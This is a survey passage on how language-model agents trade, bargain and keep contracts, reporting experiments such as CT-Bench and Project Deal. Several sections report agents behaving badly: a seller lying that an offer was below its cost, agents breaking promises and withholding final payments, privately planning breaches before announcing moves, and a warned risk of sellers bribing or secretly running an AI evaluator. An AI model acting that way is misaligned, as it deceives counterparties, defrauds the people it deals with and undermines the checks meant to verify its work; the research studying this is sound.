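| Exchange of two goods | Own values | Which good the other agent prefers | The other agent's exact values |
| Price bargaining | Own value or cost | That a profitable price exists | The other agent's exact value or cost |
| Double auction | Own value or cost | The order of buyers by value and of sellers by cost | Everybody's exact values and costs |

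"Coarse" means something different in each market, so the experiments don't establish one ideal amount of information. The information was also always true, and the values were exact numbers, whereas real traders may lie or be unsure what a good is worth to them.

The researchers also selected the markets. In most of the 90 exchange markets they built, one agent had more opportunity than the other to gain at the expense of the total. They kept only bargaining cases where a profitable price existed. The results therefore show what disclosure can do in such markets, but not how often the same problems arise in ordinary trade.

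Three measures separate seeing a good deal from closing one:

- Realised performance, *W*, scores the outcome from 0 for no trade to 1 for the best possible result. It is the realised share of gains in the exchange and the auction, and the Nash score in bargaining, where every deal creates the same surplus.
- Candidate quality, *Q*, is the score of the best offer that anybody made, accepted or not, provided that it left neither agent worse off than no trade. The auction has no such offers, so there *Q* comes from ranking the submitted prices. It is the share of gains that would result if every profitable pair in that ranking traded, even where the bid was below the ask.
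- The realisation gap is *L* = *Q* − *W*.

A low *Q* means nobody proposed a good deal. If *Q* is high and *L* is large, somebody proposed one, but the agents agreed to a worse deal or reached no deal.

### Extractive counteroffers

In one of the exchange markets, A holds two units of X and one of Y, while B holds one of X and two of Y. A values X at 45 and Y at 55, so it only slightly prefers Y. B values X at 95 and Y at 5.

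| A gives, B gives | A's gain | B's gain | Total | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One X, one Y | 10 | 90 | 100 | 50% |
| Two X, two Y | 20 | 180 | 200 | 100% |
| One X, two Y | 65 | 85 | 150 | 75% |

Suppose B offers two Y for two X, and A replies that it will give only one X for the two Y. A's counteroffer is extractive because it raises A's gain from 20 to 65 but lowers the total from 200 to 150. If B accepts, *Q* is 1, *W* is 0.75 and *L* is 0.25.

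Knowing B's exact values makes this demand safer. An agent with coarse information knows that B prefers X to Y, but not by how much. If B valued X at 55 and Y at 45, the same trade would leave B 35 worse off, and B should refuse it. An agent with full information can calculate that B gains 85 from the trade.

In one such market, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 traded one X for one Y under least information and two X for two Y under coarse information, but one X for two Y under full information. Erdogan and colleagues selected this example, and it differs from Sonnet's average result, which improved with full information.

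| Model | Gains realised, coarse | Gains realised, full |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with full information, while Grok 4.3 did better. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already realised nearly all the gains with coarse information, so exact values could improve little except their capture, whereas Sonnet and Luna could still find better trades.

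The individual gains fit this explanation. In markets where B had more room to extract, GPT-6 Sol's extractive counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the possible total, while A's fell by 22.5%. With Sonnet and Grok 4.3, both agents gained more. But extractive counteroffers don't always lower the total gain. GPT-6 Luna made more of them under full information and still realised more of the possible gains, because an agent can improve a poor trade and then haggle over it.

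The prompt encouraged extraction by instructing agents to calculate the other side's gain whenever they had exact values, and to prefer a better counteroffer if the other side would probably accept it. It also specified that equal gains and a full exchange were not objectives. The extractive counteroffers therefore partly show that the models followed instructions well.

High totals are also weak evidence of skill in these markets. In all 90 markets, the agents reach the maximum total by swapping every unit of the good that each holds in abundance. Holdings are public, so two agents following that rule would score 100% without knowing anyone's values.

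### Prices that prevent a profitable trade

In the auctions, full disclosure lowered the realised gains of nine of the ten models. In a small example of how this can happen, three buyers value one unit each at 90, 80 and 75, and three sellers have costs of 20, 30 and 35. All three pairs can trade profitably, for a total gain of 70 + 50 + 40 = 160. If buyers who know only the rankings bid 70, 65 and 60, and sellers ask 40, 45 and 50, everybody trades.

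Now suppose everybody learns the exact values and becomes greedier. The buyer with a value of 75 sees that a seller with a cost of 35 would still profit at 45, and bids 45. That seller sees the buyer would still profit at 65, and asks 65.

| Buyer's value | Bid | Seller's cost | Ask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 20 | 50 | Trade at 55, gain of 70 |
| 80 | 55 | 30 | 52 | Trade at 53.50, gain of 50 |
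| 75 | 45 | 35 | 65 | No trade, 40 lost |

The submitted prices rank the traders correctly, so *Q* is 1. But *W* is only 120/160 = 0.75, because the last pair asked for too much and could not try again.

Traders who know each other's exact values can also work out a price at which every pair would trade. If all six named 55, for example, nobody could gain by naming a different price alone. But the same is true of any other common price between 35 and 75. Buyers prefer the low end, sellers prefer the high end, and they can't talk before submitting their prices.

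Erdogan and colleagues found the following results over 30 auctions.

| Model | Gains realised, coarse | Gains realised, full |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Candidate quality stayed above 99% for every model, so the losses came from incompatible prices. With full information, sellers from all ten models asked for more above their costs, and buyers from every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. Gemini 3.7 Flash was also the only model whose total gains did not fall. The largest losses came in markets where even the least profitable pair had a lot to gain, which left traders the most room to push for a better price. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem can't explain these losses, since no values were secret.

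If buyers always bid 80% of their value and sellers always asked 20% above their cost, their bids and asks would still be in the same order as their values and costs, so the near-perfect *Q* doesn't show that the agents understood who should trade. This auction leaves less room for error than the ones in which random traders did well, because those traders could keep naming new prices.

The margins of error cover differences between markets, but not how much a model's answers vary when it receives the same prompt again. A second run could easily reverse a change as small as Sonnet's 1.6 points, but is much less likely to reverse Opus's fall of 30 points. All the models ran at low reasoning effort and might price differently at higher effort.

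### Who makes the last offer

Full disclosure raised the average Nash score of seven models in six-message bargaining. GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.71 to 0.83. Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17, even though its agents now always reached a deal. Grok's candidate quality rose from 0.79 to 0.97, which means that one agent usually proposed a nearly even price at some point, but the agents settled on a price that was far from even.

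This may be good strategy on Grok's part. The message limits were all even, and the last message could only accept or reject, so the agent that spoke first also made the last offer. If that agent knows the worst price the other side would accept, theory predicts that it gets nearly everything, whether the limit is two messages or six, because the other agent should accept even a tiny gain at the end and neither loses anything by waiting. Grok's sellers took 98.7% of the surplus when they spoke first, which is a good result for their principals, and 17.4% when the buyer did.

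GPT-5.1 followed the theory closely only in the shortest negotiations.

| GPT-5.1 sellers' share of the surplus | Two messages, coarse | Two messages, full | Six messages, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller speaks first | 68.8% | 97.3% | 74.5% |
| Buyer speaks first | 27.4% | 0.4% | 32.6% |

Several other models also moved towards even splits when they could exchange more messages. With full information, GPT-6 Sol's Nash score among completed deals rose from 0.06 with two messages to 0.83 with six, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 0.24 to 0.92. The agent with the last offer therefore often failed to use its advantage. The cause could be a habit of splitting the difference or a belief that the other side would refuse a lopsided price.

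GPT-5.1 sometimes exploited the deadline. Under full information, 17 of its 30 six-message negotiations reached the last possible offer, and in 13 of those 17 it demanded more than in its previous offer. Under coarse information, only five negotiations reached the last possible offer, and GPT-5.1 demanded more in two of them.

Information helps an agent less when it can't make offers. In two-message games where the seller spoke first, the seller's average gain was higher in all ten models when it alone knew both limits than when both sides had coarse information. When the buyer spoke first, the seller's gain stayed the same or fell in nine of the ten. A seller who can only accept or reject needs to know only its own cost. In the grocery experiment of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, where both sides named prices at the same time, knowing the other side's limit also did not help.

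### Conversation in place of disclosure

Agents that start with little information can learn from each other by talking. In six of the exchange markets, Erdogan and colleagues raised the message limit from two to twelve. GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains rose by 30.6 percentage points when agents had the least information, but by only 2.8 points when they had full information. All but two of the ten models, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, showed the same pattern.

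Agents can make false statements about their values in conversation. In one price negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.40 faced a GPT-5.1 buyer with a value of 26.60. When the buyer offered 25, the seller replied that this was below its cost, though its private note recorded a profit of 2.60 at that price. The buyer then reasoned that the cost was probably somewhat above 25 and raised its offer only to 26. The seller refused again, and the pair lost a surplus of 4.20. We can't tell from one conversation whether the lie caused the failure, because the seller might have refused 26 even without lying.

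An agent can also mishandle its own numbers. Sonnet tried to accept a loss-making price in 8 of 90 negotiations with the least information, 5 of 90 with coarse information and none with full information. In 11 of these 13 cases, it recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation. The required answer format may have contributed, because it put the decision before the explanation, so the model could decide before doing the arithmetic.

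### More goods and mixed models

Knowing each other's exact values helps agents more when good trades are harder to find. With ten goods, full information improved candidate quality for all ten models and realised gains for nine, while GPT-6 Sol's gains barely changed. GPT-5.1 realised 80.4% of the possible gains with full information and 63.8% with coarse information.

In the ten-good markets, some transfers of an abundant good reduce the total, so the rule of swapping everything abundant reaches only 43% to 72% of the maximum. The ten-good results are therefore better evidence of skill than the two-good ones, but they come from only six basic markets, each played again with the names of the goods swapped.

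In price bargaining, the effect of knowing the other side's exact cost or value also depends on the size of the surplus. When the seller's cost is close to the buyer's value, agents can easily miss the narrow range of workable prices, and knowing the exact numbers helps them reach a deal. When the surplus is large, most pairs would agree anyway, so the numbers mainly affect how they split it.

Erdogan and colleagues found this pattern when they paired GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3 with one another. When the surplus was small, full disclosure raised the Nash score of all six pairings by 8 to 78 points on a 100-point scale. When the surplus was large, it lowered the scores of the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 by 13 to 28 points and changed the others by less than 9.

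In auctions, all six mixed pairings realised 5 to 15 percentage points less with full information, so the losses don't depend on models meeting copies of themselves. Gemini 3.7 Flash had benefited from full disclosure in auctions among its own copies, but every mixed pairing that included it lost. In the exchange, the pairing of Sonnet and Grok 4.3 gained 11 to 24 points, while the pairing of GPT-5.1 and Gemini lost about 10 points in the markets where one agent had more room to extract.

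### Giving the values to a mediator

If knowing exact values helps agents find good trades but also encourages greedy demands, one solution is to give the values to a third party with no stake in how the gains are divided. Erdogan and colleagues tried this with four models in the 30 exchange markets where B had more room to extract. A third copy of the model, told to maximise total gains, proposed one trade. A and B then privately accepted or rejected it, and the trade took place only if both accepted.

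With full information, the mediator came close to the largest possible total. When the agents negotiated directly, all four models did better with coarse information than with full information. Direct negotiation also beat mediation when information was limited, because the agents could learn by talking, while the mediator had to propose a trade using only the information it had.

The mediator's neutrality is only one possible reason for its success. Nobody could make a counteroffer, so even a greedy agent could not replace a good proposal with an extractive one. The two procedures also used different prompts. Letting two self-interested agents negotiate without counteroffers would help separate these causes.

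The researchers also gave the mediator the true values, which a real mediator would have to ask for. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, the buyer and seller privately report their values to a coordinator, who decides whether a sale takes place and at what price. Their limit applies however clever the coordinator is. A seller who expects its report to affect the price still has reason to exaggerate its cost.

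Bringing in the mediator after the parties have agreed on a price can weaken that incentive. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested this with people who negotiated the sale of a fictional web domain. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while haggling, because the seller could use it to demand a higher price. Once the price is settled, revealing the deadline is safer and may lead to a faster transfer that suits both. In a procurement experiment that Yang and Nyarko cite, suppliers who knew which location the buyer preferred recommended it 42% of the time before the auction and 94% of the time after winning it.

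In their own experiment, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately after they made a deal, then proposed a revised agreement that replaced the original only if both accepted. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposals kept the original price in 73 pairs and mostly added new terms, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements contained any terms besides the price.

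Participants with a mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, against 4.90 for those without one. Some of that difference may come from the attention of being interviewed, since the comparison group had no interview. Yang and Nyarko also did not measure what the new terms were worth, and people may accept a clause about transfer fees simply because it does no harm.

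## Promises and contracts between self-interested agents

In the trades described so far, the market program usually carries out a deal as soon as both sides accept it. Much real trade takes longer. A customer may pay a builder months before the house is finished, and a supplier may have to retool before the customer pays anything. Whoever acts first depends on the other side's promise. The commitment problem is that a purely self-interested agent has no reason to keep a promise once it has what it wanted.

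A promise that costs nothing to make and binds nobody is cheap talk. Breaking an agreement for one's own gain is called defection.

### Hold-up

The commitment problem can prevent a worthwhile investment even when nobody has promised anything. Suppose a supplier can spend 8 to adapt a machine for one customer, which raises its value to that customer from 10 to 22. Nobody else has any use for the machine, and the two negotiate the price afterwards. Once the supplier has spent the 8, the customer can offer a price of 1, and the supplier accepts because selling reduces its loss from 8 to 7. A supplier that foresees this does not adapt the machine, so the pair lose a net gain of 22 − 10 − 8 = 4, a problem economists call hold-up.

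A contract can solve the problem by giving the customer an option to buy at 15 and ruling out any other sale. The customer will pay 15 for a machine worth 22 but not for one worth 10, so the supplier adapts the machine and earns 15 − 8 = 7. If the customer may let the option lapse and then make its own offer, it can offer 1 again, and the contract no longer protects the supplier.

In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play this game once per pair. The human figures come from a laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz (2011).

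| Contract | Human pairs in which the seller invested | Agent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Option at 15, renegotiation allowed | 67.2% | 0% |
| Option at 15, no other sale possible | 90.9% | 100% |

Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the increase among humans from 41.5% to 67.2% occurred because a price in a contract, even one the buyer can avoid, affects what people feel entitled to. The price had no such effect on the agents. When the researchers asked new buyer agents what they would pay for an adapted machine, none offered more than 1.

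The agents responded to the terms of the option rather than just repeating a rule that options protect investment. When Yao, Ye and colleagues changed the option price so that adapting the machine would lower the seller's profit, 184 of 185 sellers declined to adapt it. When sellers could name the price themselves, all of them invested without a contract. This is strategic skill in the sense used here, but without a binding contract it left the agents with less joint gain than the human pairs.

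### Reputation among agents that can restart

People often keep promises because they expect to deal with each other again. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example, the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns 0. If the victim never cooperates again, the defector gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, compared with continued cooperation. When another round follows with probability δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so defecting brings no net gain on average if δ is at least ½. At δ = 0.8, the defector gains 1 now but loses an average of 4 over later rounds.

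This calculation assumes that the victim, or whoever hears about the defection, can recognise the defector. But a software agent can shut down and return under a new name, and if strangers trust the new name as readily as the old one, the defector loses nothing. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that weighs the one-off gain from cheating against the future business it would lose through a damaged record, plus the expense of starting again. In their model, a good record gives the agent more to lose, but it also attracts larger orders, which give the agent more to steal.

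Buyers can discourage cheats from starting over under a new identity by distrusting every newcomer, though this also hurts honest newcomers. Buyers can also demand a deposit that a seller loses by cheating, but Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits raise the cost of honest business too.

Reputation works poorly among language models even when they can't change their names. Tewolde and colleagues matched six models with one another in four games like the prisoner's dilemma. On a scale from 0% if everybody defects to 100% if everybody cooperates, the models scored 7% with no help and 59% when the same players met repeatedly. When partners changed every round but could see each other's records, they scored 32%, and adding the records of earlier partners lowered this to 23%. The models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. With enforceable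 contracts, which the players proposed and voted on, they scored 80%.

In Erlei and Meub's expert-services market, buyers reacted mostly to prices, so dishonest sellers kept their customers. Letting buyers remember individual sellers helped only a little. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents rate one another after each negotiation and use the ratings in the next. As the title indicates, recognising a trustworthy partner does not guarantee a good agreement.

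### The board and the score in CT-Bench

CT-Bench, the version of Colored Trails that Wyse and colleagues built in July 2026, tests promises and contracts in one game. Two players, Red and Blue, start in the top-left corner of a 4 × 4 board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. Both corners are green, and the other 14 squares are half red and half blue. To enter a square, a player must give up one chip of its colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue with 14 blue and 2 green.

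A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, and one who doesn't scores 0. The shortest route takes three steps across and three down, so it uses 6 of a player's 16 chips. The player finishes with 10 chips and 20 + 5 × 10 = 70 points, and the largest possible joint score is 140. If Red uses a chip to make a move for Blue, Red's score falls by 5 and Blue keeps a chip worth 5, so the joint score is the same whichever player supplies the chip.

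The rules stay the same on all 80 boards, but the arrangement of colours changes how much the players need each other.

| Board type | Number | Who can finish alone | Best joint score without cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | Both | 140 |
| Mutually dependent | 20 | Neither; each needs two chips from the other | 0 |
| Asymmetric | 40 | Only Red | 70 |

Two players who never cooperated could therefore average 50% of the maximum over the whole set, so 50% is the right baseline for the results below.

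The prompt describes the agent as selfish and tells it to cooperate only if it will "strictly benefit". It also lists each player's best route and the chips that route requires, so the test mostly measures bargaining and cooperation rather than pathfinding.

### Trades, promises and contracts

In direct trading, the players swap chips immediately, so neither has to trust the other. In the "pay for partner" mode, they promise to pay for a number of each other's future moves, but either player can refuse when the time comes.

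The temptation is greatest near the goal. If both squares next to the goal are blue, Red can't finish without Blue's help. A Blue player who has already received all the help it needs gains nothing by giving up a chip, and each chip it keeps is worth 5 points.

In some games the players can first negotiate a contract, with up to eight turns to agree. Another model, Qwen-3-235B, acts as judge. Wyse and colleagues tested three types:

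- **Square transfers as code.** The players agree who pays for which squares. The judge turns this into a structured list, and both confirm it. The program then moves the chips automatically, and a player who has run out of the promised chips scores 0.
- **Square transfers in natural language.** The players negotiate the same kind of agreement, but the conversation itself is the contract. The judge rereads it at each turn and decides whether it covers the proposed move.
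- **Points transfers.** Each player promises the other between 0 and 20 points, payable on reaching its own goal. The program makes the payment at the end.

### Making help worthwhile for the stronger player

Consider an asymmetric board where Red can finish alone in six moves and Blue needs one red chip.

| Agreement | Red | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Red pays for one of Blue's moves | 65 | 75 | 140 |
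| Each pays for one of the other's moves | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Red pays for one move, Blue transfers 18 points | 83 | 57 | 140 |

Red loses 5 points by helping for free. An equal exchange of moves leaves Red no better off, so a selfish Red has no reason to agree. Any transfer above 5 points makes helping worthwhile for Red. The contract doesn't oblige Red to hand over the chip, but Red receives the 18 points only if Blue finishes, so it gains 13 points by doing so.

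On a board of this kind, two copies of GPT-4.1 agreed that Blue would give Red 18 points, after Red asked for 20 and Blue offered 5. Wyse and colleagues present this as a success for aggressive bargaining. However, if the transfer led to the scores above, Blue would receive 57 of the 70 points that cooperation creates. An even split of the gain would require a transfer of 40 points, twice what the rules allow, so the cap protects Blue, the weaker player.

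### What the contracts changed

These averages are for six models in pay-for-partner mode, each playing against a copy of itself. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when scores are equal to 0.5 when one player has everything. "Both gained" means both players on an asymmetric board beat the score they could have reached alone.

| Contract | Joint score, share of maximum | Both finished | Both gained | Gini | Promises broken |
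|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 0% | 0.18 | 32% |
| Squares, as code | 89% | 79% | 6% | 0.12 | 29% |
| Squares, natural language | 75% | 57% | 9% | 0.21 | 33% |
| Points | 78% | 62% | 10% | 0.17 | 30% |

The code contract clearly raised the joint score by replacing some promises with automatic transfers, but agents broke almost as many of their remaining informal promises as before.

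In direct trading, where the swap is immediate, the same contract raised the joint score only from 81% to 84%. The small gain is what one would expect if the contract mainly helps by solving the commitment problem.

The gains came mostly from three models.

| Model | Joint score, no contract | Joint score, code contract | Promises broken, no contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97% | 96% | 13% |
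| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 93% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 84% | 83% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 88% | 23% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 66% | 90% | 39% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 52% | 82% | 94% |

Without a contract, Qwen-3-30B did barely better than two players who never cooperate. Llama 4 Maverick came close to the maximum score, but this is not clear evidence of skill. In pay-for-partner mode without a contract, no model ever reached an outcome that benefited both players on an asymmetric board, so Maverick's stronger player must often have helped for nothing, against its instructions. In direct trading without a contract, both Maverick players gained on 42% of these boards, but the two Llama models also often made trades that brought them no benefit. Such generosity raises the joint score, but it would be a fault in an agent trading on someone else's behalf.

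The models did badly on asymmetric boards because the obvious deals don't benefit the stronger player, Red. To profit from an exchange of moves, Red must get more help than it gives. If Blue pays for two of Red's moves and Red pays for one of Blue's, Red ends with 75. But Red's solo route contains no blue squares, so it has to find and negotiate a new route on which Blue can help. Instead, in 49% of code contracts on these boards, each player paid for the same number of squares. The weaker player's average score rose by 68% with the code contract, while the stronger player's did not change significantly.

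Points contracts don't require a new route, and they left both players better off more often than other contracts did. The rates were still low: both players benefited on 10% of asymmetric boards in pay-for-partner mode, compared with none without a contract, and on 26% in direct trading, compared with 20%. Agreeing to exchange points for help was evidently easier for GPT-4.1 than following through. It signed every points contract in pay-for-partner mode, but in five runs of each asymmetric board it never reached an outcome that benefited both players.

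Natural-language contracts could leave agents worse off than having no contract. On mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 46% of games with a natural-language contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a code contract. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, so coverage does not explain the difference between them. Each player needed help with two squares, which left some help still to arrange. With a natural-language contract, players made half as many further arrangements, and 94% of their refusals cited the existing contract as a reason, compared with 74% under code. The agents seem to have treated the incomplete natural-language contracts as complete.

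Knowing the other player's position also affected who gained. When two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiated points on asymmetric boards, the stronger player gained a net 12.9 points when both could see each other's chips and routes, but 5.1 when neither could. This resembles the value capture that Erdogan and colleagues found with full disclosure.

Red always opened the negotiation, and it got about 60% of the promised points even on boards where the players had equal positions. Some of its advantage on asymmetric boards therefore comes from speaking first.

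### When a reliable agent meets an unreliable one

Wyse and colleagues tested what happens when an agent that keeps promises meets one that does not, which self-play can't show. They paired GPT-4.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and with Qwen-3-30B on the 20 mutually dependent boards. Without a contract, Haiku kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, while Qwen kept 6 of 133.

When Qwen moved first, it used GPT-4.1's help to reach the goal and then stopped cooperating. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With the code contract, Qwen averaged 65.2 and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5.

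Two Haiku agents, by contrast, averaged the maximum of 70 points each without a contract and 65 with the code version. When both partners keep their word anyway, a contract doesn't solve any problem and gives them another chance to make mistakes. An agent could therefore benefit from asking for a contract only when it has reason to doubt its partner.

How often a model keeps its promises varies with the game, however. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents write a private plan, announce a move and then act, over ten rounds of six games. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 62% in another. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10% to 99%. In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had already written more than 90% of the breaches into their private plans before announcing a move.

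Agents can sometimes break their announcements without hurting anybody. In one game, five diners split the bill equally. Each earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but any single diner gains by ordering the expensive dish. GPT-5.2 agents broke 97% of their announcements, ordered the expensive dish and earned 2. Maverick agents broke 98%, but they had announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they earned almost 3. Agents in mixed groups understood each other less well. Some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as non-binding, and the resulting gaps in earnings lasted all ten rounds.

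In a companion experiment reported in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models departed from an announced action in 57% of one-off scenarios, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers had written the announcements, so the models may not have treated the promises as their own.

### Newer models and contracts nobody enforces

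The models in CT-Bench are no longer among the strongest, and more capable agents are not necessarily more reliable. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on unenforced supply contracts that run for 11 weeks, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. To study how models carry out a contract separately from how they negotiate one, the researchers gave each model a ready-made contract and a partner program that complied for as long as the model did.

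GPT-5.6 Sol agents acting as customers broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. They earned about 6% more than a program that fulfilled the contract. Claude Opus 5 defected in 42% of games as a supplier, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. The models defected about as often when contracts were easy to fulfil, so difficult terms don't explain the defections.

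The agents' only goal in the standard prompt was to maximise their own payoff, and withholding the last payment achieves that when there is no penalty and no future business. Adding a ban on defection, or a statement that the parties would deal with each other again, greatly reduced defections but also lowered the agents' earnings. The models can evidently keep a contract, but a firm may prefer to leave out such instructions if keeping contracts loses it money.

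Negotiating such contracts was harder than trading squares on a board. When prices and deliveries were predictable, the models agreed on efficient terms. In one highly unpredictable setting, the average deal benefited both sides in only three of nine model pairings. The models rarely specified what should happen if a delivery fell short, and prompting them to do so did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

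### Who enforces the contract

Enforcement in CT-Bench is free, immediate and almost always correct. Wyse and colleagues found three errors among 1,155 moves that the judge approved under natural-language contracts, though that count would not include moves the judge wrongly refused. The players also can't renegotiate a signed contract. Renegotiation made a large difference in the hold-up experiment, where the option led every seller to invest, but none invested under the same option once the buyer could make a new offer.

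Enforcement is harder outside a simulation. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that nobody can sue an agent, and proposes programs that hold the payment and release it automatically when the work meets set conditions. (A court can still reach the person or firm behind the agent, if anybody can identify them.) Such a program can verify that a chip has moved or a calculation is correct, but not whether a report is good. Some payment systems therefore let a third agent inspect the work before the seller is paid. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, warns that a seller could bribe this evaluator, or secretly run it and approve its own bad work.

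## Trading on behalf of people

In most of the tests described so far, the principal is fictional and the prompt states what each good is worth to them. An agent that trades for a real person has to learn what that person values, often from a short conversation, so it can bargain well and still buy the wrong thing.

An agent represents its principal faithfully when it acts on what the principal wants, including what the principal did not think to mention. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of the instruction "buy me new shoes". The principal also has a shoe size, a budget and perhaps a delivery deadline, and an agent that takes the instruction literally may ignore them.

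An agent makes an error about its principal's wishes when it misjudges what a good is worth to that person. It makes a trading error when it accepts worse terms than it could have got, or misses a worthwhile deal. Suppose a novel is worth $20 to the principal and a cookbook is worth $9. The novel's owner would sell for $8 and the cookbook's owner for $4. The agent wrongly estimates that the novel is worth $10 to its principal and the cookbook $16, so it buys the cookbook for $5.

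| Outcome | Worth to the person | Price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right book at the lowest price | $20 | $8 | $12 |
| Wrong book at the lowest price | $9 | $4 | $5 |
| What the agent did | $9 | $5 | $4 |

The wrong choice of book cost the person $7, and imperfect haggling cost another $1. Scoring the deal by the agent's own estimates would miss the $7 loss, because by those estimates the agent gained $11 out of a possible $12.

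### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each volunteer's answers went into their agent's prompt. Each had a $100 budget, which the company paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what their agent had bought and sold.

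The agents traded for a week on Slack. They took turns in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They wrote in ordinary language, followed no fixed bargaining procedure and could not consult the people they represented.

The researchers ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and belongings. Only one led to real exchanges, and participants did not learn which until they had completed a survey. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Counting both purchases and sales, the average participant took part in about five deals. Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for such a service.

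### What a stronger model was worth

In two of the markets, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

Models were assigned to participants at random, so differences between participants favour neither model on average. If participants had chosen their own models, Opus agents might have got higher prices because the people who picked Opus owned better things or gave clearer instructions. The people and goods were the same in both mixed markets, so the researchers could also compare the same person or item under each model.

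Opus users closed about two more deals each than Haiku users. If the model made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in a thousand experiments. The researchers estimated price effects from the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, each with a margin of error of $2 to $2.50. Both differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

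In one case, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, several buyers competed for it, and it sold for $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35.

For an item that would sell for $12 between two Haiku agents, the estimates imply these prices:

| | Haiku buyer | Opus buyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Haiku seller** | $12.00 | $9.55 |
| **Opus seller** | $14.68 | $12.23 |

If both sides switch to Opus, the price hardly changes. So the price advantage that the stronger model gives its user comes from trading with people who have a weaker one.

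It is unclear whether the extra deals that Opus users closed in the mixed markets increased the total gains from trade. The four markets averaged about 196 deals (782 in total), but the real market, where everybody had Opus, produced only 186. Some of the Opus users' extra deals may therefore have come at the expense of Haiku users, who were competing for the same goods and budgets.

The price estimates cover only items that sold, and nobody assigned buyers to sellers at random. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities. Finding a keener buyer can benefit a seller as much as haggling better, but only haggling is bargaining skill.

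The raw averages are even less reliable. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably in part because the Haiku and Opus buyers bought different goods.

### Whether people noticed

Before learning which market was real, participants saw their results from all four and rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides and 1 and 7 meant unfair to one side or the other. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise that they are worse off.

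The fairness averages are weak evidence for this because ratings of deals that are unfair in opposite directions can cancel out. If 1 means unfair to the buyer and 7 means unfair to the seller, a person whose Haiku agent overpaid for one item and sold another for too little might rate the deals 3 and 5. Those ratings average to 4, the midpoint, even though the person noticed both problems.

The satisfaction ratings do not have this flaw. Participants were 0.22 points on a seven-point scale more satisfied with Opus's deals, a difference that chance could easily produce.

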